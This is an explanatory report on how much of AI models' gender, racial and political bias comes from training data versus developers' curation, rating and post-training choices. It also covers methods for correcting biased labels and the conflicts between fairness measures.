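The paper summarises this as a linear fit predicting 60 to 70 percent of gender bias. That figure is R², which measures how well the data predict the differences between words, not how much bias there is. Suppose women appear in 20, 40 and 60 percent of the training pictures for three jobs, and a model draws women in 0, 20 and 40 percent of its pictures. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model's share of women is 20 percentage points lower than the data's in every job. A model can therefore amplify the bias in its data even when R² is high.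 *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier work in which image-labelling models were more gender-biased than their training data.

Some of the remaining 30 to 40 percent comes from the method of measurement rather than from the models. Changing the pictures used to test CLIP moved R² by 0.14, although the model and its training data stayed the same. Some may also come from indirect links in the data, as when a word often appears in captions beside another word that accompanies pictures of men. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so curvature explains little of the remainder.

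Girrbach and colleagues could not determine how much racial bias passes from the data to the models, because too few captions paired the words with people who did not look white. Race was also harder to label. The classifier agreed only moderately with the human checkers, who agreed with each other only slightly more.

### Changing the documents and retraining

Even a strong correlation between a dataset and a model's bias does not prove that the dataset caused the bias. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection than LAION-400M, yet the figures from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The two collections probably contain similar pictures, since both came from the web.

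Within a single dataset, pages about nurses may often use "she" and also describe nurses as gentle or motherly. If a model associates nurses with women, it could have learned this from the pronouns or from the descriptions. Because the two occur together, researchers cannot tell which by counting pronouns. They can test this by changing only the pronouns in the training text and seeing whether the association changes.

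Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) carried out such an experiment in *Rewriting History*. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the models saved at intervals during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. The researchers took a saved copy, altered some of the documents that came next in the training data, and resumed training. The new copy started from the same point as the original and was trained on the documents in the same order, so any consistent difference between the two must come from the alterations.

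They measured gender bias with 783 pairs of sentences, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The two sentences in a pair differ only in the gender of the pronoun, and the model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. Bias is the gap in accuracy:

bias = accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype − accuracy when it does not

The researchers picked out pairs that the model answered correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then found the documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs. They changed "he" to "she" throughout for professions in which most workers are men, and "she" to "he" for those in which most are women. A grammar program helped with words like "his", which becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

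This reduced the bias for both groups of professions in both models they tested, which had about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller model started out more biased and improved more.

The researchers also retrained copies on the unaltered documents. This turned out to be essential because even identical training runs gave slightly different models, as the work was spread across many processors a little differently each time. Since the researchers had selected pairs on which the model showed bias, some of that bias would also probably have disappeared by chance in any new run. Comparing the copies trained on altered documents with those trained on unaltered ones removes both problems.

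The experiment is good evidence that pronouns near a profession help cause the bias, but it does not show how much of a finished model's bias they cause. The pronouns were altered for only 500 training steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger, all early in pretraining, and training on later documents might have restored the bias. An earlier study of another model family, Pythia, swapped pronouns late in pretraining and also reduced gender bias.

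It is also unclear whether the models learned something about particular professions. Turning "he" into "she" in every document that mentions a carpenter makes "she" more common in the text as a whole, and the researchers did not require the pronoun to refer to the carpenter. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents that mention none of the professions would show how much the overall increase in "she" matters.

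The same researchers also tested how removing documents affects the learning of facts. When a model had just learned a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, they removed the documents that mentioned both names from the batch it had read immediately before, and retrained it. Accuracy on such facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing rule. When they removed every document that mentioned either name, up to 44 percent of the batch, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case. Which words occur together therefore affects what a model learns, but earlier documents and indirect connections probably contribute too.

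### A model that did not follow its word counts

Models do not always simply repeat the frequencies in their data, as speech translation shows. The English words "I have become a student" do not reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use *diventato* for a man or *diventata* for a woman. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied how models make this choice when they translate into Spanish, French and Italian. The models had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form appeared in it. On average, the masculine form accounted for about 70 percent of the uses.

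If a model followed these counts for each word, it would always choose the form that was more common in training. The table, calculated from the paper's counts for its main model, shows how often that model chose the feminine form instead of the masculine one.

| Translation into | When the masculine form was more common in training | When the feminine form was more common in training |
|---|---|---|
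| Spanish | 173 of 394 (44%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |
| French | 130 of 317 (41%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Italian | 140 of 332 (42%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The percentages are fairly close, whereas a model that followed the counts would have 0 percent in the middle column and 100 percent in the last. The last column also contains so few cases that chance could explain much of the difference.

The model used the speaker's voice to choose a gender. When Conti and colleagues masked the parts of the recording that most influenced this choice, they could reverse it in 37 to 47 percent of cases. Those parts often coincided with the word "I". Most researchers had expected pitch to matter most, but the model relied more on other frequencies that also differ between men's and women's voices.

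This is what one would expect of a well-fitted model, because it predicts the average label for everything it is given, and here that includes the sound of the voice. Suppose the masculine form of a word makes up 70 percent of its uses, and a recording sounds 20 times as likely to come from a woman as from a man. The odds of the feminine form are then

(0.3 / 0.7) × 20 = 8.6

or a probability of about 90 percent. If the recording sounds only twice as likely to come from a woman, the odds are 0.86 and the probability is 46 percent, so the model would choose the masculine form. A request to draw "a picture of a sailor" contains no voice or other clue to gender, which may be why the counts predicted so much more in the LAION-400M study.

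The training data still influenced the translations. When the researchers replaced the recording with zeros, leaving the model only the language patterns it had learned and the words it had already written, it gave the masculine form an average probability of 74 to 81 percent. That is higher than the masculine share in the training data, although the model was never trained on input without sound. With the recordings restored, it chose the right gender for 91 to 94 percent of the masculine terms but only 77 to 81 percent of the feminine ones.

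Conti and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general preference for masculine forms rather than memorising a gender for each word. Their main comparison cannot fully establish this, because a clear voice would hide a preference attached to a particular word. Comparing each word's frequency in training with the model's preference without audio would be more revealing. But they also tested models of another design, which used the voice less and chose the right gender for fewer than half of the feminine terms. Those models should have depended more on the word counts, but they followed them only slightly more closely.

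## The values developers add through curation, labelling and later training

Developers of language models decide which web pages to keep, which languages to include, whom to pay to judge a model's answers, and what counts as a good answer. Their values may differ from those of the people who wrote the pages. For example, a company can collect text written mainly by Americans, hire raters in another country, and have its own staff write the rules the raters follow.

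Someone has to make these choices, just as someone has to define churn, so it is more useful to ask how much each choice changes the finished model.

### Filters and annotators

A filter can change the balance of opinion in a dataset without anyone intending it. A developer might have 400 newspaper articles and 600 forum posts about a proposed tax. If 60 percent of the articles and 40 percent of the posts support the tax, so do 48 percent of all the documents. If a filter for well-edited text then keeps 90 percent of the articles and 30 percent of the posts, support rises to 53 percent.

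In practice, the choice of filter may have a limited effect on political balance. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The four pretraining collections each contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers also measured whether the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as tighter limits on migration. The collections leaned the same way on all eight, with an average correlation of 0.96, although the lean on free-market economics was roughly twice as strong in some collections as in others. All four consist mostly of English text, so a developer who wanted a different balance would probably need different sources, not just a different filter.

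These figures depend on human judgment too. To check the program that classified the documents, two annotators read 200 of them and marked each as supporting, opposing or neutral on the policies. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.65. If they used the three labels equally often, they would agree on a third of the documents by chance, and a kappa of 0.65 would mean they agreed on about 77 percent. Kappa was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Whoever settles the disputed documents decides what the program should count as support for a policy. The instructions also affect the labels. Ceron and colleagues count support for a "liberal society"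 as left-leaning, which many libertarians would dispute.

### Whose ratings count

A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then usually train it on comparisons in which a rater has picked the better of two answers. In one common method, a separate program learns from these comparisons to score answers. Developers then train the model to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to how it behaved before this stage.

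Take a question with two possible answers, one blunt and one tactful, which the model gives equally often. Raters in one country prefer the blunt answer 80 percent of the time, and raters in another country 20 percent of the time. If four-fifths of the raters come from the first country, 68 percent of the ratings favour the blunt answer, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. Under perfect training, the result is

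odds after training = odds before training × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the model gives the blunt answer 68 percent of the time, matching the raters. Lowering β to 0.2 raises this to 98 percent. If only 30 percent of the raters come from the first country, raters prefer the blunt answer 38 percent of the time, and a model with β = 0.2 gives it 8 percent of the time. Hiring different raters reverses the model's usual answer, and lowering β almost removes the minority's view. Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model to reproduce the proportions in its text.

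The choice of example answers can also have a large effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained models on one of two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and GPT-3.5) or Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). They then asked the models 550 questions about contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

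Training a small Llama 3 model on the WildChat dataset raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Both runs started from the same model, so the choice of dataset caused the difference.

Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's decision about how its chatbot should handle politics can affect other developers' models when they are trained on the chatbot's recorded answers.

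Training the models afterwards on a standard set of comparisons usually changed their stances less. The researchers attribute this to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair mostly expressed similar values. They call the changes minimal, but that seems too strong, since one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. When the researchers built pairs that differed clearly in values, this stage could also reshape a model's stances.

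### Principles in writing

Some developers publish the values they train their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct its work within the limits set by both.

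OpenAI does not present its Model Spec as neutral. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) links the document to the company's belief that control of AI and its benefits should not be limited to a few people. A critic who thinks elected officials should set the boundaries can point to the published document and object, which is much harder to do with an unpublished filter or guide for raters.

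A published principle still has to be interpreted. "Care", for example, includes following the relevant social and professional norms, but these differ between countries, so someone has to decide whose norms are relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases. A model also may not behave as the document describes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

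### Nineteen models on the same political figures

If developers' values reach the finished models, models from different countries should describe politics differently. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), using 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study.

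The researchers avoided political questionnaires because a model's answers can change with the wording. They chose 3,991 politically relevant people born after 1850, each with a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They gave each model a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in whichever of the six languages the model supported.

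They also tagged each person with political positions, such as a favourable view of the European Union, using 61 tags adapted from a scheme for analysing party manifestos. For each combination of model and language, they then averaged the ratings of the people with each tag. The main difference between these sets of averages ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. The next accounted for 11.3 percent and ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power.

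Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models gave especially low ratings to critics of China. Jais and Silma, two models designed for Arabic, were at the far conservative end of the range. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, was an outlier near the other end when it answered in French or Spanish.

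The language of the prompt shifted the ratings in similar ways. Models rated critics of the West more favourably when answering in Russian, and supporters of China more favourably when answering in Chinese. The researchers then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English, to combine the two influences. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much more favourably.

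Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Alibaba's Qwen was more sympathetic to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, a difference Buyl and colleagues connect with Baidu's focus on the Chinese market. But they found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok more than Gemini. This fits poorly with the paper's title, "Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators", because few people would say that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share an ideology.

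The study gives good evidence that the language of a prompt matters. When one model answers in two languages, its training is the same both times, so training alone cannot explain the difference. It is less clear what the language changes, because each model rated its own descriptions. In Chinese, a model may have described a person differently or rated a similar description more harshly.

The comparison between companies cannot show what caused the gap between Gemini and Grok, because they differ in their web text, filters, raters and written principles, and any of these could explain it. Buyl and colleagues conclude that design choices matter as well as the texts available in each language, but they count the selection of texts as a design choice and say they did not aim to identify causes. Some regional groups are also very small, with two models from Arab countries and three from Russia.

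### Before and after post-training

A better way to separate web text from later training is to test the same model before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven small open models, three Western and four Chinese. They wrote 79 stories about conflicts between two unnamed countries, filled in the names from a list of eight countries, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. In one story, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers, and also asked who had acted less justifiably. They based their main results on the 31 stories in which the models usually reversed their answer to the opposite question, as a real preference would require. They measured a preference for China as

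log(probability of choosing China) − log(probability of choosing the other country)

The table gives the results for the Chinese models in English. A value of 0 means no preference, and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. For the last column, the models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before they chose.

| Model and company | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with reasoning |
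|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | 2.91 | 0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | 0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Post-training moved three of the four Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it, so six of the seven shifted in the direction that matched their origin. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5 percent of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of 3.2 percent.

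Qwen's odds went from nearly even to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. But when the model could reason first, its final choices favoured China barely more often than the other country. The other three Chinese models leaned against China after reasoning.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a model may have a preference before post-training that their questions do not reveal. Qwen's neutral result before post-training is fairly convincing because the model almost always gave one of the two permitted answers. Mistral's result is unreliable because its pretrained model almost never gave either answer. GLM's "before" version may already have had some post-training.

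The study's title also separates data from post-training too sharply. The example answers and ratings used in post-training are themselves data, which developers wrote, bought or selected for a purpose. Bladon and Bent could not tell which part of the process caused the shifts, or whether any company intended them. A preference for one country could be a side effect of training a model to be helpful or to refuse dangerous requests.

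Ceron and colleagues' results suggest that web text matters more than Bladon and Bent's title implies. Before any post-training, OLMo 3's stances on the eight policies correlated at about 0.92 with those in its pretraining data. After fine-tuning, they correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data contained a smaller share of political documents, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, and the stances were stronger on five of the eight policies. A correlation over eight policies cannot prove a cause, but it is consistent with pretraining setting the direction of a model's opinions and later training strengthening them.

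Both studies could be right about their own subjects. People often argue about welfare and migration on web pages, but those pages contain nothing about an invented clash between Canada and Indonesia. Researchers could run the country test on the saved copies of OLMo from each training stage to see when a preference first appears.

### Biased programmers or biased data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared the influence of data with that of the people who write the code. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most on a university course and the rest freelancers, each built a program to predict people's mathematics scores from facts on a job application. Each program then scored the same 20,000 people, whose actual results on an international test the researchers knew. The researchers also measured bias with a correspondence experiment, which compared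 predictions for applications that differed only in the person's sex.

They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received a sample that over-represented people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got both the reminder and a plain guide to correcting an unrepresentative sample.

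| What differed | Result |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Less bias, with one-third of the benefit coming through engineers' greater effort and stronger response to incentives |
| Reminder | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Reminder and technical guide | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder |
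| Engineer's sex, minority status or score on a test of implicit bias | No evidence of a difference in bias |

The researchers conclude that biased data caused most of the bias. Their experiment is strong evidence for this in the situation they created, where every engineer had the same task and the researchers had already chosen the label and the sample. In a company, the engineers or their managers often make those choices, and their prejudices could affect the choices more than the code. A biased sample may itself result from a programmer's bias. Only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment also provides little evidence about those groups.

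The mix of engineers did make a difference to accuracy, because two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's. If two programs have equally large random errors with a correlation of r, averaging their predictions gives

variance of the average's error = (1 + r) / 2 × variance of one program's error

Averaging removes 10 percent of the variance when r = 0.8 and 30 percent when r = 0.4, but it cannot remove a bias that both programs share.

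### Language models that screen résumés

If language models simply mirrored the prejudices in their data, we might expect them to favour white-sounding names, as some employers do, and men for jobs that people associate with men. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found a pattern like this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested models that turn a résumé and a job description into vectors and rank applicants by how similar the two are, and found that these models favoured white and male names.

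A later experiment by An and colleagues, which they describe in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), found the opposite for sex. They created about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications and names that suggested a sex and race. Five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores relative to those for white men.

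| Applicants | Difference in score | Difference in the chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

About 35 percent of all applicants reached 80. If white men reached it at the same rate, then 33.6 percent of Black men and 36.7 percent of Black women did. The impact ratio between those two groups is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. An employer who compared all Black applicants with all white applicants could also miss the problem, because the advantage for Black women would hide the penalty for Black men.

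The two studies' results may differ because they gave the models different tasks. A similarity score depends on how closely a name's vector fits the language of a job description, while a chat model's score depends partly on how its developers trained it to judge people. An and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for some biases during human feedback or later training, but they also think the web text could be the cause. They did not test the models before post-training, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

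Age also matters. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT favoured young women but older men, so a finding that a model "favours women" may hold only for the ages, jobs and instructions tested.

These opposite directions are good evidence that not every model copies society's usual prejudices. The models' preferences may still come from data, since developers also use examples and ratings to correct bias. An employer cannot predict which way a model will lean from how human recruiters discriminate, so it has to test the model it uses on its own kind of applications. The developers of the five chat models have since released newer ones, which may have different preferences.

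### The American demand for neutral AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. Companies may still sell other models to customers outside the federal government.

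Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, rejects neutrality as a goal. He told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that it "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because people from different cultures disagree about what is neutral and any model has to emphasise some things over others. Buyl and colleagues add that governments can restrict speech and information by abusing a vague neutrality requirement. An order that singles out one side's ideology as its example gives that worry some support. Ceron and colleagues object to equal balance as a standard because giving every opinion the same chance would mean including defences of Nazism.

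De Bie's claim goes too far. Bladon and Bent's test defines a limited kind of neutrality, in which a model should judge two countries alike if they do the same thing. A government could require tests like this for political parties as well as countries, but the tests would not settle how a model should describe Edward Snowden or which facts about a real war it should mention first.

Even limited neutrality is hard to achieve by instructing a model. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell by 56 percent on one form of the question and 36 percent on the other, but did not disappear. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple instructions did little to reduce models' preference for particular countries' versions of historical events. Changing a model's internal calculations may work better.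 *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that a simple intervention of this kind reliably moved models' political answers in several languages. A vendor could use such a method to pass a neutrality test or to push a model in whatever direction a customer wanted.

Buyl and colleagues would prefer governments to require openness about design choices and to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. De Bie compares this with press freedom, which protects newspapers with different views without requiring each one to be neutral. The executive order allows some openness by letting vendors disclose ideological judgments through documents such as a model's instructions and specifications. One weakness of the press comparison is that newspaper readers can see that two papers disagree, but a job applicant rejected by a model cannot find out what another model would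 have decided.

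## Correcting the data and choosing what counts as correct

A developer who suspects that a set of records is biased can correct the labels, the features or the model's predictions. Each correction depends on an assumption about what the records would have contained without the bias, and the developer can rarely check that assumption using the records alone.

### Repairing the labels

The most direct repair is to keep the features, collect a new label for the same cases and retrain the model. The researchers who studied health costs did much the same when they tried labels based on illness. This helps only if the errors in the new label differ less between groups than the errors in the old one. A university that doubts its past admissions scores could ask new readers to score the old applications again, but the new readers may share the old ones' prejudices. Isley and colleagues add that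 collecting better labels is often too expensive or not feasible.

Reweighting keeps the old labels but changes how much each example counts in training. Take the firm that hired 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, all equally able. If the developer counts each hired woman six times, the weighted data has 60 women hired and 40 rejected, which matches the men's hiring rate of 60 percent. But perhaps the managers were too generous to men as well as too hard on women, and both groups should have been hired at the overall rate of 40 percent. The developer should then count each hired woman about 2.7 times and each hired man about 0.44 times. The table alone can't determine which correction is right.

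Both corrections also multiply every woman's odds of a favourable label by the same number. That is right if the managers penalised all women equally. If they penalised only mothers, the new weights will overcorrect for women without children and undercorrect for mothers.

A related method adjusts the loss function for the rate at which each group's labels are wrong. If clerks record a share e of a group's repaid loans as defaults, and make no other mistakes, then

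real repayment rate = recorded repayment rate / (1 − e)

In the earlier bank example, the records show that 70 percent of women repaid. The real rate is 80 percent if e is 0.125, and 70 percent if e is 0. The bank does not know e, so by choosing a value it decides whether to blame the clerks or low wages for the gap between women and men. Isley and colleagues object that both methods rely on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels.

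### Repairing the features or the predictions

Other repairs do not change the biased labels. Isley and colleagues compared several of these repairs using the admissions scores they had distorted in favour of men. They judged each repair by the share of women in the simulated class and by the officers' original scores for the students in it.

Redaction removes signs of group membership, such as names and pronouns, before a program turns the documents into numbers. The program then passes a correspondence experiment by design, but redaction works only if the developer's list of signs is complete. In the admissions data, other details often still revealed an applicant's gender, so the list was incomplete.

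Removing group membership from the data can also make a bias harder to correct. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of teachers whose recommendation letters are biased against one race. If teachers rate students from group B one point too low out of ten, a student from group B with a 7 will do as well in college as a student from group A with an 8. When equal numbers of students from each group have a 7, a model that predicts college grades without data on group membership will treat them all as 7.5, which is too low for B and too high for A. If the data includes group membership, the model will learn the difference from the students' later grades and correct for it.

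In this case a feature is biased and the label is not. When the label is biased, a column recording group membership has the opposite effect, because it helps the model learn the bias. A developer who does not know whether the feature or the label is biased cannot know whether to delete the column.

Orthogonalisation removes the part of each feature that correlates with group membership. In its simplest form, it subtracts each group's average from its members' values. If women's average grade is 3.6 and men's is 3.4, a woman with 3.7 and a man with 3.5 both end up with +0.1. This is a good correction if biased graders caused the 0.2 gap, but if the women's work was better, it removes an advantage they earned.

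Isley and colleagues prove that if the features retain no information about gender, any admission rule based on them will, on average, admit men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. If women are half of the applicants but two-thirds of the best ones, they will still get only half the places. In the comparison, orthogonalised models admitted a class with lower original scores than the rubric models described below, and still showed moderate bias in the correspondence experiment. The researchers think this is because the method ignored real differences between male and female applicants. They also warn that the method could itself count as illegal balancing by gender.

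Marginalisation changes only the prediction. The developer makes a male and a female version of each application, scores both, and averages the results:

final score = w × (score of the male version) + (1 − w) × (score of the female version)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, the same for everyone. Since a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications now get the same score, the correspondence experiment again finds no bias. The method assumes that any difference between the two versions' scores is unjustified.

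The earlier example of public service shows how this can go wrong. The labels were fair, and the model correctly added an average of 1.24 points for women and 0.60 for men. With w at 0.5, everyone gets 0.92, so women lose 0.32 points on average and men gain the same amount.

Something similar seems to have happened in the admissions data, where the model preferred women before the researchers added any bias. Averaging removed that preference along with the added bias against women. Marginalised models generally did better than the other repairs of this kind, but they admitted substantially fewer women than rubric models did, and the class they admitted was much less academically prepared.

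### Scoring applications on a rubric

Isley and colleagues recommend a repair that specifies what should count rather than what should not. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to draw up 396 measures that officers consider important, on subjects such as coursework, work experience and the content of letters. They used language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series to score each application on these measures, then trained a model to predict the biased scores from the measures alone.

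The rubric contained little information about gender. A model trained to guess gender from it reached an AUC of 61.7 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for the original embeddings. The rubric models showed almost no bias in the correspondence experiment, no matter how distorted the labels were. Using them to select applicants produced the most gender-balanced classes of all the methods compared, and the classes with the highest original scores. The rubric classes also did well on earlier grades and admission test results, but were not always the best.

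However, the comparison favors the rubric. The researchers treated the officers' original scores as correct, and they wrote the rubric with help from the same office. If the officers overvalued unpaid internships, the rubric would probably include internships, and the test would reward a model for overvaluing them too. The main result is therefore that a rubric can recover the officers' judgment after someone has distorted it, but we still don't know whether that judgment was sound. The researchers report similar results when they replace the officers' scores with other labels, which reduces this concern.

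Biased labels can also distort the weights a model gives to rubric items. If women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, the model may learn to undervalue public service. Isley and colleagues simulated a related problem by adding points for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still passed the correspondence experiment and admitted more balanced classes than models based on embeddings. But the quality of the class fell as the bonus grew, because the rubric included a student's subject.

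Writing a rubric takes a lot of time and expert knowledge. A rubric also deliberately leaves out group membership, which is a drawback where the group matters, as it can in predicting some medical risks. And someone has to decide what belongs on it. The researchers note that there is no agreement on what admissions should reward, giving leadership experience as an example.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

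Developers also have to decide how to judge a repaired model, and some reasonable standards conflict. Calibration requires that, among people to whom the model gives an 80 percent chance of repaying a loan, 80 percent in each group repay. Equal error rates require that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and likewise for people who would default.

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant a score of either 80 or 20 percent, and the lender approves those who score 80. Each group has 100 applicants.

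| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80 percent | 50 people, of whom 40 would repay | 20 people, of whom 16 would repay |
| Score of 20 percent | 50 people, of whom 10 would repay | 80 people, of whom 16 would repay |
| Share who would repay | 50% | 32% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

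The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a reliable borrower has an 80 percent chance of a loan in A and only a 50 percent chance in B.

The lender could close that gap by also approving 48 of B's 80 low scorers at random. About 80 percent of B's reliable borrowers would then get loans, but so would 62 percent of those in B who would default, compared with 20 percent in A. Fewer than four in ten of B's approved borrowers would repay. The lender could instead turn away three in eight of A's high scorers, including 15 people who would have repaid, without helping anyone in B.

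No cleverer model can avoid the conflict entirely. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the lender approves, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. For every 100 applicants, the lender approves 100 × p × t people who repay. For each of them it also approves (1 − v) / v people who default. Dividing the approved defaulters by all the defaulters in the group gives

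share of defaulters approved = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

If v and t are the same in both groups but the base rate, p, is not, the share of defaulters approved has to differ between them. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation to show that the standards conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores*. The standards can all hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

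Professional and legal standards in the United States emphasise different measures. As Raghavan and colleagues explain, under the American Psychological Association's principles for employment tests, a test should not systematically predict too high or too low for one group, but the principles explicitly state that fairness does not require equal outcomes. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule begin with differences in selection rates between groups.

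The theorem applies to whatever base rates are in the data, so a developer should first check whether those rates are accurate. If B's 32 percent is too low because clerks recorded late payments as defaults only in that group, correcting the labels would shrink the conflict and might remove it. If the figure is accurate and is low because employers pay B less, the conflict remains, and someone has to decide which borrowers should bear the errors.

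### Does correction impose the corrector's values?

The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law, recently argued against correction in unusually strong terms. Its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concerns the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. On this view, even a rule that does not mention race is intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance.

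Its main example is a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better on the exam, and the city corrected for this by throwing out the results, which denied promotion to the candidates who had earned it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing out the results was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that using them would have been illegal.

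The argument for correcting data goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The court held that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". By the same reasoning, an employer that trains a model on old records without correcting them has still chosen who will be hired. It has also chosen a label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, and that choice affects the results even when the data is left uncorrected. Health systems that used uncorrected cost data gave Black patients fewer places in care programs than they would have if they had used uncorrected data on chronic conditions.

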